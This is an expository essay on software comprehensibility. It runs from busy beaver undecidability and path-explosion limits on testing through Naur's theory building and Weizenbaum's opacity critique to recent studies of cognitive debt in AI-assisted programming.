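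Brubaker's *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* compares the problem to the Collatz conjecture in number theory. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any starting number if you keep applying one rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to prove this for decades. The sixth busy beaver number depends on Antihydra, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed that number as unsolved in late November 2026.

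Antihydra is understandable in the ordinary sense. Its table specifies every step, and Racheline's rule describes what the steps achieve. Anyone can find out what the tape will look like after a million steps by running the machine. But no one yet knows whether it will ever halt.

Antihydra may have a proof that nobody has found yet, but for some larger machines, the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics rests, cannot settle whether the machine halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, reports in its September edition that a user of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announced a machine of this kind with 256 states. Such machines usually search through every possible proof from the axioms and halt if they find a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove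 their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the machine runs forever either. We can explain in one sentence what such a machine does, even though the axioms cannot settle whether it halts.

### The number of paths

Shops and payroll offices seldom run programs that depend on open problems in number theory. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), John Symons, a philosopher, and Jack Horner accept this and grant that engineers can set aside cases like the halting problem. But they argue that engineers will then face a different obstacle in testing.

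Symons and Horner had already set out the argument in *Software Intensive Science* (2014). An execution path is one possible route through a program's branching instructions. An instruction such as "if the order is above €50, skip the delivery charge" creates two paths. Each further branch doubles the number, so a second makes four and a third makes eight. A program of *M* lines with a two-way branch every *N* lines therefore has 2^(*M*/*N*) paths.

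Symons and Horner say real software averages about one branch every ten lines. A program of 1,000 lines then has 100 branches and 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. They calculate that testing every path at one test per second would take about 10^13 times the lifetime of the universe. They set the practical limit at about 300 lines, which they say a team could test in five to ten years. That limit is slightly too high, because a 300-line program has 2^30 paths, which they give as about a hundred million but is about a billion. Testing a billion paths at their rate would take over 30 years, so the limit is closer to 280 lines.

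Faster testing barely increases the length of program that can be fully tested. Equipment that ran a million tests per second would finish testing the 300-line program in about 18 minutes. But a millionfold increase in speed covers only 20 more branches, or 200 more lines, in the same time. Symons and Horner also point out that an automatic tester is itself software that somebody has to test.

The formula gives only a rough count. If a program checks ten times whether the customer lives in Germany, most of the 1,024 combinations can never occur. But loops add paths that the formula leaves out, and a path may work for one price and fail for another. Even with these corrections, a program of ordinary size has too many cases to test exhaustively.

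Symons and Horner conclude that nobody can in general know how errors are distributed in software much longer than 300 lines. They contrast this with a simple thermometer, where a scientist may learn from about 100 readings how large the errors tend to be. In software, they argue, testing one path may reveal nothing about the next.

This goes too far if it means that sampling is useless, because testers can sample runs instead of paths. If a million randomly chosen orders go through an online shop without a failure, the failure rate for orders of that kind is very probably below three in a million, however many paths the code has. Symons and Horner see much merit in a related method, in which engineers run a system for a long time and record its errors, but object that it covers only a tiny share of the paths. That matters when a rare failure would do serious harm or when conditions change.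 Before the blackout, GE Energy's alarm software had run for more than three million hours without the collision that made it fail.

Symons and Horner use pacemakers as an example of where a small failure rate isn't good enough. If a pacemaker's software took an untested path, it could disturb the wearer's heartbeat. Manufacturers therefore usually keep the software simple enough to test every path, but experimental pacemakers that doctors can control over the internet have far too many paths to test them all.

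The huge number of paths makes a program's behaviour hard to predict, but it is much less of an obstacle to explaining a run afterwards, because each run takes a single path. If the 1,000-line program contains no loops, a programmer investigating a failure has at most 100 branches to follow and can ignore the other 10^30 paths.

### Newman's reply

Julian Newman of Birkbeck College in London argued in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (2015) that a large software system becomes opaque when its developers fail to divide it into manageable parts, not simply because it is large. Newman was responding mainly to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had argued that no human can know every relevant step of a computer simulation, but the reply applies equally to the path argument. Newman agrees that nobody can check every path from beginning to end, but does not think well-designed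 software requires it.

Suppose a team splits the 1,000-line program into ten modules of 100 lines without changing its total length or number of branches. Each module has ten branches and so 2^10, or 1,024, paths. Testing every path in all ten modules takes 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 tests, or less than three hours at one test per second. If the team adds more modules of the same size, the number of tests grows in proportion to the length of the program, so a system of 100,000 lines would need about a million.

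This calculation works only if the interfaces hold. An interface is the agreed list of what a module receives from other modules and what it gives back. It holds if the module's behaviour depends on nothing else that another module can change. Then a test of the tax module remains valid whatever the other nine modules do. Besides testing each module, the team only has to check that the modules fit together, for example that the tax module doesn't return cents where the invoice module expects euros.

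If two of the ten modules share data that isn't declared in their interfaces, the team has to test those two together, as a single unit of 200 lines with 2^20 paths. The total rises from 10,240 tests to more than a million, or to more than a billion if three modules share the data.

Such leaks are common in real systems. In the online shop, the refunds page bypasses the payments component's interface by reading card details directly. Programs running on the same machine compete for memory and processor time, so one can slow another down without exchanging any data with it. Timing is especially easy to overlook. An interface may specify which records an Enactor can change but not how long it may take, and in the Amazon outage the delay made the old plan dangerous.

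Newman cites a study of defects in a large, long-lived system. Defects that spanned more than one component took over 20 times as many changes to correct as those within a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to survive into another release. This fits the claim that poor division makes software hard to understand. However, the study covers only one system, and defects that span components may also arise from harder problems.

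The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that some subjects cannot be divided cleanly into modules. In a climate model, the modules for different parts of the system interact continually. Lenhard and Winsberg called this "fuzzy modularity" and concluded that when such a model fails to match the data, scientists cannot locate the source of the failure. Newman blames poor engineering practice and sees nothing in complex simulation that prevents good practice. This may be true of many of the hasty fixes in scientific code. But the ocean and the atmosphere constantly exchange heat, so even a well-engineered climate model has to include that interaction.

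The Amazon case partly supports Newman. The clear division between the Planner and the Enactors made the failure easier to explain afterwards, but did not help anyone foresee it. Good architecture makes a system much easier to explain and somewhat easier to predict, provided its designers have thought of the ways its parts can affect one another.

### What a proof can guarantee

A single argument can cover every path through a program, whereas testing covers them one at a time. For example, a program might add up a basket by starting from zero and adding each price in turn. Before the first item, the running total is zero, which is correct. If the total is correct after some number of items, it is still correct after the next, because the program has added that item's price. These two steps show that the final total is correct for a basket of any length.

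Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to whole programs. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then prove mathematically that the program meets it. In one approach, a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. This is compatible with Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that succeeds for every program. Engineers need a proof for only one program, and they can design that program to make the proof easier. In 2009, operating-system developers proved that the C code of seL4, a small kernel (the central part of an operating system), meets its specification.

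The guarantee has conditions. The proof for seL4 originally assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. A specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Symons and Horner count a program as correct if it does what the specification requires, even if it also does other things. They mention software that gives an administrator access to a system and can also let an intruder in. If the specification of the shop's checkout omits refunds, a proof that the checkout is correct doesn't cover refunds.

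Symons and Horner also argue that nobody can completely verify any software that must implement arithmetic, which includes almost all business and scientific programs. They concede that probably no working scientist in the field is trying to. They also credit model checking, the kind of automatic check that Newcombe and colleagues ran on their TLA+ outlines, with impressive practical results.

By 2026 AI systems were writing many such proofs, and their work on the Turing machines of the busy beaver project shows their progress clearly. In February, a user in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) of the community around Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had produced proofs for the four-state machines. Most were shorter than the existing proofs, though the user acknowledged that the model had seen those in training. The July edition of BusyBeaverWiki's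 *TMBR* (2026) reports that a contributor used Claude that month to translate the proof for five-state machines into Lean. The translation lacked only two machines, the last of which was added eleven days later.

The six-state machines required new proofs. Each machine is a program, and each solution is a proof about what that program will do. On 8 September the project's list had 964 undecided machines, counting equivalent machines once. It fell to 797 by the end of September and to 608 by 30 October. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's increase in solutions to AI solvers.

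A program is easier to specify than commercial software when the only question is whether it halts. Before an AI system can prove a payroll program correct, somebody has to state exactly what the tax law requires. AI can help write that statement, but a proof checker can't confirm that the statement matches the law.

AI-written proofs have also widened the gap between knowing what a program will do and understanding why. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a 120-state Turing machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, then unproved for 167 years, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the hypothesis, developed with Claude, so Shunia's machine runs forever. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that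 the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

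## What is missing when nobody understands a system?

The staff who run the old payroll program could read its code, find the instruction that rounds one allowance down, and use a trace to see exactly when it runs. They still wouldn't know whether the rounding comes from an old tax rule, a promise to a trade union or a programmer's mistake, so they don't dare remove it. Somebody once knew the reason but never wrote it down. Much of the software that people call incomprehensible could be explained in principle, but the people who could explain it have left.

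### The theory in the programmers' heads

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that this kind of knowledge was the main product of programming and the code and documentation were secondary. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) supports this view with two cases.

In the first case, group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated code, many written design discussions and a contract for personal advice. It sent its plans to group A for review. Several of the most important plans ignored facilities already built into the compiler, which the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined its simple structure. Group A spotted these problems at once and proposed simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers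 later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

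Naur said that the experienced programmers had a "theory" of the program, using the word in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People have a theory of an activity if they can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of the payroll program knows which part of the company's pay practice each piece of code handles, and why the code is written that way. When asked to add parental leave, the programmer also sees which existing function it resembles. Naur argued that rules cannot capture this ability to see resemblances, just as they cannot capture how we recognise a face or a tune.

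The argument helps explain why architecture erodes. A programmer can usually make a given change in several ways that all produce correct behaviour. Some extend the design while others are patches stuck onto it, and only someone who has the theory can tell which are which.

Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may go on producing useful results for years, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone. But he later describes such a revival as costly and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original. He advises a new team to discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

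The milder claim has better support. Group B had trouble extending the compiler well, but neither case suggests that programmers couldn't work out what the code did. Group A could also explain what it knew whenever it had a specific plan to consider. Perhaps the obstacle is that nobody can write down in advance answers to every question later programmers will ask. Barn and Clark raise a different objection, that one program may have several theories and that people must be able to state these independently of the program. In the payroll office, an accountant's theory of the program would differ from a programmer's, and might outlast it.

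Rewriting a system from scratch has its own risks. In Scientific American's *Software's Dirty Little Secret*, Grady Booch recalls that Microsoft tried to rewrite its word processor, Word, this way in 1991. The new version never quite matched the old one, and Microsoft went back to the old code. Code that people have used for years contains solutions to many problems that nobody has listed, and a team that throws it away has to find those problems again.

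### How few people hold the knowledge

In the same interview, Booch described most knowledge of software as "tribal", meaning that it exists more in programmers' heads than in any manual. Even the source code can be lost. When Booch was collecting historic programs for a museum, he could not find the original source code of IBM's mainframe operating system, and he reported that IBM didn't have it either.

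Researchers measure how thinly knowledge of a project is spread with the "truck factor", the smallest number of people whose departure (if a truck hit them, for example) would leave it without expert knowledge. In 2016 Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that it was only one or two for 65 per cent of them. They used records of who had written which files. These are an imperfect guide to who understands the code, because they leave out people who have read it carefully but never changed it and include authors who have forgotten it.

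Avelino and colleagues later found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects had lost their core developers, and that new developers had taken over 128 of those. These takeovers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a dead program can never be revived. However, some of the newcomers may have learned from the people they replaced, which Naur thought was the proper way to pass on a theory.

Programmers spend much of their time building such knowledge even when nobody has left. In a study published in 2018, Xin Xia and colleagues recorded 3,148 hours of work by 78 professional programmers, who spent an average of about 58 per cent of their time understanding existing code.

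Other technologies have this problem too. An essay in Eurozine describes the James Gregory Telescope in St Andrews, which is the largest in Scotland and more than fifty years old. Its many modifications are recorded only in fragments, kept in different places. Its operation depends largely on Roger Stapleton, a retired computer scientist who learned its layers of technology from different periods in his spare time. The telescope has a truck factor of about one, but Stapleton's work shows that a patient person can learn a poorly documented system.

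### Weizenbaum's claim

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the much more sweeping claim in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) that the largest programs had already become incomprehensible. Teams built them over many years, and by the time people began to use them, most of the original programmers had left or moved on to other work. From then on, no single person or small team could understand how they worked.

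Weizenbaum concluded that organisations would make decisions by rules nobody knew explicitly, and that the rules would become "immune to change", because any substantial alteration to a system nobody understood would probably stop it working. His examples included programs that selected targets in Vietnam and war games at the Pentagon. Nobody could be held responsible for the results of such programs, because in a real sense the programs had no authors.

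Weizenbaum blamed the systems' lack of a theory, not just their size. Two programs the article mentions, Mathlab for advanced mathematics and Dendral for chemistry, rested on explicit theories. Unless there was a programming error, a user who disputed a Mathlab result was disputing mathematics that anyone could look up and check. The military systems were patchworks of techniques, with no theory to consult. Weizenbaum (1975) described how such a patchwork grows when a part fails unexpectedly and a programmer fixes the visible symptom. Since nobody has a theory of the whole, programmers can discover how its parts affect one another only "piecemeal and by experiment".

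A system did not have to be enormous for nobody to understand it. Eurozine's essay quotes a 1987 interview in which Weizenbaum gave the example of Globus, a simulation of the world economy that had about 10,000 lines of code and that nobody could properly comprehend. The Firefox web browser has about ten million lines. Weizenbaum's explanation was that large systems are the product of a history that is no longer available.

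Weizenbaum overstated the difficulty of change when he wrote that nobody liked the operating systems of certain large computers but nobody could substantially change them. In those same years, IBM's programmers were changing OS/360, one of the largest operating systems, release after release, though at a rising cost.

The claim about understanding is true of a single person, but less obviously true of an organisation. In the online shop, one programmer may understand payments and another the stock count. Neither can explain the whole shop, but together they might explain any particular failure. Knowledge divided among many people is still knowledge, although it is easier to lose, because a company may not notice which part of it goes when an employee leaves.

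### Incomprehensible to whom, and for what?

Ronni Rosenberg, who wrote a master's thesis at MIT under Weizenbaum, tried to define the term more carefully in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980). Rosenberg argued that whether people can understand a system depends on the context in which they use it and the standard by which they judge it, rather than on the system alone. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but opaque to the analysts who have to modify it.

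The thesis distinguishes several meanings of understanding a system. One is being able to trace how it produced a particular result, which is seldom practical in a large system. Another is having a theory of what it does, which lets people predict its results and notice errors. Rosenberg's example was MACSYMA, a very large program for solving calculus problems. Most of its users knew nothing about its code, but they knew calculus, so they could recognise a wrong answer. Their understanding was enough to use the program, but not nearly enough to correct it.

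Rosenberg also explained that patches pile up because programmers under pressure to get a system running again apply them even when they have learned, from finding the fault, that the system needs a different structure.

Some knowledge never gets into the program. When Bank of America designed a computer system in the late 1960s, the designers found that no organised set of rules covered the work of banking. Staff had handled unusual transactions informally, often case by case, and this had worked well enough for the bank to grow very large. The system needed explicit rules, so the bank had to establish some. According to Rosenberg, these rules changed the bank itself by discouraging staff from adapting decisions to individual customers. Even a complete record of the new program would not have included the judgement staff had used before.

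Rosenberg was most concerned about unjustified trust. People who rely on a system they can't check must either redo its work or accept its results. Most accept the results, and after a while they stop thinking of this as a choice. How much that matters depends on how the system can affect people. Rosenberg was willing to accept less reliability in an academic program than in air traffic control.

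This account is more useful than Weizenbaum's because a manager can ask who lacks what knowledge, and for what task. But trusting a system does not always require understanding how it works inside. Eurozine's essay gives the example of aircraft in which electronics carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Manufacturers install several versions of the critical systems, with different software from separate teams and partly different hardware. If one version disagrees with two others, the two overrule it. The passengers, and probably the pilots, could not explain any of the programs, but they have a reason to trust the combination. Rosenberg accepted that severe testing could justify some confidence. People are most at risk when they have neither an explanation of a system nor a test of it.

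### Four kinds of opacity and their cures

The sociologist Jenna Burrell instead divided opacity by its source. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) examines software that sorts and ranks people and messages, such as spam filters and credit scoring. It distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy by companies or states, by the technical illiteracy of those affected, and by the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work.

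Disclosure ends secrecy, such as that around the trading programs of the flash crash, but it may reveal code that outsiders cannot yet follow. The Atlantic Council cites GrayFish, espionage software linked to the US National Security Agency. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky had all its code but understood only a fraction of what it could do.

When people don't understand a program because they lack the skill, they need training or an expert they trust to explain it. A bank customer who has been refused a loan does not have to learn programming if a consumer organisation can employ a programmer.

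Disclosure and training are not enough to overcome Burrell's third kind of opacity. The Eurozine essay describes a Twitter spam filter that its writer programmed by hand. The filter applied a few yes-or-no tests to each account, such as whether more than 17 of its last 20 messages contained a link. It added a point for each "yes", subtracted one for each "no", and classed an account with three points as a spammer. Anyone who can read the code can see why the filter rejected an account. A machine-learning filter sets the importance of each feature by trial and error, and it may use a great many features. Chris Volinsky, whose team competed for a Netflix prize for film recommendations, told the essay's writer that the final program combined more than 800 models and that there was "no way to comprehend that fully". The possible remedies are to use a simpler method or to research how the trained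 system works.

Lost knowledge is a fourth kind of opacity. Unlike with the other three, somebody once had the explanation. The reason for the payroll program's rounding has been lost even though nobody is hiding it, the staff may be excellent programmers, and the code contains no machine learning. Even the hand-written spam filter could become opaque in this way, since only its author knows why the limit was 17 links and not 15. The easiest remedy is to ask the author. If that is no longer possible, somebody has to reconstruct the explanation from what remains.

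### Software as an organism

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, proposed in *Overcomplicated* (2016) that people study such systems the way biologists study living things. Farnam Street's *The Need for Biological Thinking to Solve Complex Problems* quotes the argument at length. Physicists often study many identical parts that follow uniform laws. Old programs, like organisms, have many different parts and a long history of small modifications. Field biologists study a few species rather than trying to understand a whole ecosystem at once, and they record what they find and stay aware of how much they have left out.

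In software, this means examining one part at a time and cataloguing bugs, because each failure exposes a connection nobody had noticed. It also means disturbing the system on purpose, as biologists do when they expose bacteria to radiation or toxic chemicals to produce mutations and see what changes. Engineers can feed a program unexpected inputs or switch off one of its parts to find out what it tolerates.

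The historian Amir Alexander, who reviewed the book in *The Rise of the Kluges* (a kluge is a clumsy fix that works), replied that collecting facts is only half of biology. The eighteenth-century naturalist Linnaeus collected specimens, but he also devised a system to classify all living things. Alexander thought that people who study technology should likewise keep looking for a general theory. Arbesman does not reject this, and according to Farnam Street he treats the two approaches as complementary. The Atlantic Council's writer complained that the book is in places an unsatisfying collection of anecdotes.

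The comparison probably understates what engineers can do. They can make a perfect copy of a program, run it on the same inputs as often as they like, and change a single instruction to see what happens. A biologist cannot return a whale to an earlier state and try again, or ask its designer about its mating behaviour. Engineers also know that somebody wrote most of the code for a reason, though not always a good one.

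### Recovering what was lost

Suppose the payroll office assigns an engineer to find out why the program rounds the allowance. If the source code survives, the engineer can search it for every instruction that uses the allowance and work backwards from the rounding. If only the compiled program is left, reverse engineering takes longer because the engineer has to translate the machine code into something more readable and invent new names for the parts.

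Experiments can then settle what reading the code leaves unclear. The engineer runs a copy of the program on invented employees who differ in only one respect and may discover, for example, that it rounds the allowance only for staff who are paid weekly. Next, the engineer removes the rounding from the copy and reruns last year's payroll. If this changes only one column, by a few cents, the rounding probably has no hidden connection with the rest of the program. Finally, the engineer compares the date of the code with the dates of old tax rules and wage agreements, and may find one that required the rounding.

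By reading and experimenting, the engineer can establish how the program behaves and what would happen without the rounding. The engineer can only infer the reason for the rounding from the documents, and may settle on a plausible one that never occurred to the original programmer. This is an example of Naur's warning that a revived theory may differ from the old one. For most purposes the difference does little harm. The company needs to know whether it may remove the rounding today, which depends on current law rather than on what somebody thought in 1986.

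The same methods worked, though slowly, on Toyota's tangled code and on the alarm software in Ohio. AI tools make reading code much faster. The bank Morgan Stanley reported in June 2025 that a tool it had built on OpenAI's models had gone through nine million lines of old code since January. The tool described the code in plain English so that programmers could write modern replacements, and the bank estimated that it had saved them 280,000 hours. The estimate doesn't measure how many of the descriptions were wrong.

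A fluent description of how a system works can be wrong without looking wrong. Eurozine's essay discusses a 2016 program that identified birds in photographs and gave reasons, for example that a bird was a Kentucky warbler because it was yellow with a black cheek patch. One system identified the bird, and a second system received the name and chose a suitable description. The reasons were true of the species but unrelated to how the first system had recognised it. An AI tool that explains the payroll program might similarly mention a tax rule that fits the rounding but didn't cause it.

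Engineers can check such an explanation by testing a prediction that follows from it. For example, a test with one monthly employee could disprove the tool's explanation that only weekly staff are affected. Engineers can check a translation into a modern language by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs, though this covers only the paths those inputs take.

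### A test for missing knowledge

To distinguish lost knowledge from deeper obstacles, we can ask whether a team could explain a system's puzzling behaviour if it had complete records and as much time as it wanted. The records would include the system's code, its inputs, its past versions and the reasons for each change.

The answer is yes for the payroll program and for the alarm software in Ohio. The payroll company therefore lacks only records and working hours, both of which cost money. For Antihydra the answer is no, or at least not yet, because its record is already complete and more documentation would not remove a limit of that kind. Trained neural networks are a harder case, since a company may hold every weight and every training example and still have no explanation of the network. The test also assumes that somebody had reasons that could be recorded, which may not be true of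 code that an AI system wrote and no person studied.

No real team has complete records, but a team can still try the test on a small scale. It can give an engineer who did not write the system a week to explain one behaviour that nobody understands. If the engineer finds an explanation that correctly predicts what the program does in new cases, the knowledge was missing but recoverable. If not, the team has at least learned that a week was too short, and may have learned which records it needs.

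Naur would object that records can never contain a theory. His objection matters for a team that, like group B, wants to extend a program gracefully. The test sets a lower standard, because a team can explain why a program rounds a number without being able to design its next version.

The condition "as much time as it wants" is a more serious weakness. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), pointed this out in 1960, in a passage Weizenbaum quoted. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they made, but warned that they might not do so until long after it had finished its task. GE Energy's engineers explained the alarm failure in Ohio weeks after the operators had needed to know about it.

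## Do engineers understand the code that AI writes for them?

The old payroll program is hard to explain because the people who knew the reasons behind it have left. A team can also struggle to understand code that an AI system wrote last week, even though the code is readable and passes its tests, and everyone involved still works there. The engineer who asked for the code described what it should do, tried it out and accepted it, but nobody ever learned how it works.

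*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a university course in which student teams used AI to build software products. One team moved fast until the eighth week, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places and progress stopped. The students blamed messy code. But when Storey questioned them, none could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

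### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Technical debt builds up when shortcuts in the code save time now but make later changes harder. Storey adds two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software, and intent debt is the lack of a written record of the software's goals, constraints and reasons. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the difference between what a team understands of its software and what it needs to understand to work on it. The debt therefore depends on the task, since a team may understand a program well enough to run it but not nearly well enough to change how it handles tax.

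Suppose an AI agent adds discount codes to the online shop. If it copies the same price calculation into three files, the shop has technical debt, because a programmer will have to correct any error three times. If nobody on the team knows that the new code subtracts the discount before adding tax, the team has cognitive debt. If nobody wrote down which order the company wanted, the team also has intent debt, and even a programmer who fully understands the code cannot tell whether the order is a mistake. An agent could probably merge the three copies in a few minutes, but that would remove only the technical debt.

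Cognitive debt existed before AI, and the payroll company built it up by letting people retire. Storey argues that AI makes the debt grow faster and makes it harder to notice. Programmers who write code, even bad code, have to work out what it does as they go, and so begin to form what Naur called a theory of the program. Programmers who accept finished code can skip that step, and the tests will still pass.

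### An experiment with planted faults

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) reports an experiment on how well people understand code they have just produced with AI. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional programmers. The experiment used three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program alone, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third.

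In this crossover design, every participant worked under every condition, so the researchers could compare each person's results across conditions. They varied which task went with which condition. Participants read each task description before learning how they would do the task, and nobody told them that they would later have to understand the code.

Once a participant's two programs had passed a set of tests, the experimenter planted four faults in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition. The experimenter also planted five faults in a ready-made solution to the third task, which the participant had never seen. The participants then searched for the faults by reading the code, without any tools.

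| Code | Share of faults found | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the AI chat | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants were 20 per cent faster with their own code than with the AI-assisted code, and found 11 per cent more of the faults. But they did much better on the AI-assisted code than on the unseen code, so they had learned something about it by writing prompts and judging the answers.

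The gap between self-written and AI-assisted code is the less certain of these results. After adjusting for skill and task order, the researchers estimated that finding a fault took 22 per cent less time in self-written code, but their data were consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 1 to 38 per cent. Memory also played a part. Participants said they spotted 59 per cent of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 per cent in the AI-assisted code.

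In this experiment, programming took almost 25 minutes on average without the AI and about 14 and a half with it. Participants therefore saved about ten minutes with the AI and lost only half a minute when searching for faults, but they missed about one more fault for every three programs. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on what the missed faults do.

Participants who relied heavily on the AI understood less. Those whose programs contained more of the AI's lines, and those who pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each fault. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it does not show that reliance caused the poor understanding, since a bored participant might both copy more and search less carefully. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described being done once the tests passed.

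The tasks were also far from ordinary work. Each program was a single function, and participants searched it in the same session, so they didn't have to remember months later how dozens of functions fitted together. The AI was Qwen3-32B, a modest model that the researchers ran on their own hardware with its reasoning mode off. In ten trials it never solved the grading task on the first attempt, so participants had to get involved. A stronger model would have needed less correction, which might have left participants with less understanding, but it might also have written code closer to what they expected.

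### What people do with the AI's answer

Oertel and colleagues tested a chatbot from which people copied code themselves, whereas Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edited people's files. They asked 54 students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some students used the agent. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

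Students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements than those who used the chatbot, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Beginners using the agent produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. The agent and chatbot groups then had to extend their games with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the chatbot from the start did better.

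*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured how well programmers learned a new library, not how well they knew their own code. The 52 participants had never used the library, Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. While coding, half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

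Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 per cent for the group with the assistant and 67 per cent for the other group. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

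Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and grouped the assistant's users by how they worked. Four people who left all the coding to it were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39 per cent. Four who kept asking it to find and fix errors were the slowest and scored 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are too small to establish which habit is best, and more skilled programmers may have had better habits. But the two who questioned the assistant about its code show that someone can take code from an AI and still understand it.

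### Studies that found little difference

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without and then with the AI tool GitHub Copilot. With Copilot the students worked faster and their code passed more tests, but their scores for understanding the application hardly changed. This is weak evidence that Copilot does not harm understanding. Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which could have hidden a loss of understanding. With only 15 people, the study could have detected only a large effect. After writing code, students with higher understanding scores went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as those with lower scores.

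Oertel and colleagues summarise another experiment, with 21 participants, that found no major difference in comprehension overall. But participants who let the AI lead struggled to explain their work or apply it elsewhere.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which programmers, working without AI, changed code that others had written with or without it. The trial found no reliable evidence that the AI-assisted code took more or less effort to change. This is compatible with the fault-finding experiment, because AI-assisted code may be no harder than other code for a newcomer to work on, but the person who commissioned it also starts out partly unfamiliar with it.

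The experiments are small and short, and none followed a team for months. But they all indicate that a working program is no longer good evidence that its author understands it.

### Code that nobody reads

Participants in these experiments could easily have read all their code, but that is becoming difficult at work. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its agent Claude Code had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its codebase as of May 2026. Engineers may still have read much of that code.

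Lyu and colleagues also interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents, and some described reading the code as hopeless. One had written no code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines, or nearly 800 per working day. Another said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and people had started to give up on reading them. One organisation used to produce about four million lines of AI-generated code a year and expected to reach fifteen million a month.

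These interviewees work at the forefront of the field, but the habit is common elsewhere. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers. A quarter said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it, as did about half of those with more than eight years' experience. Another 30 per cent said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. Of all respondents, 93 per cent agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand at the time. Careful readers reported fewer bugs in code they had accepted, but the survey relied on people's own estimates of their habits and mistakes.

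Romero described an extreme case, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge developed with Claude. Mathematicians can accept its millions of lines unread because a proof checker confirms every step and the statement it proves is short. The online shop has only tests, which cover the cases somebody thought of.

### Handing the code back to the AI

Tavantzis and colleagues collected 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources to learn how practitioners experience cognitive debt. The writers report that the debt stays hidden while the software works and becomes a serious problem when something breaks. One contrasts a ten-minute repair by someone who understands the system with a "four-hour forensic investigation" by people who do not. Others describe engineers who cannot explain code they have added, avoid parts of the system they no longer trust, or approve a change after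 a glance because it looks polished.

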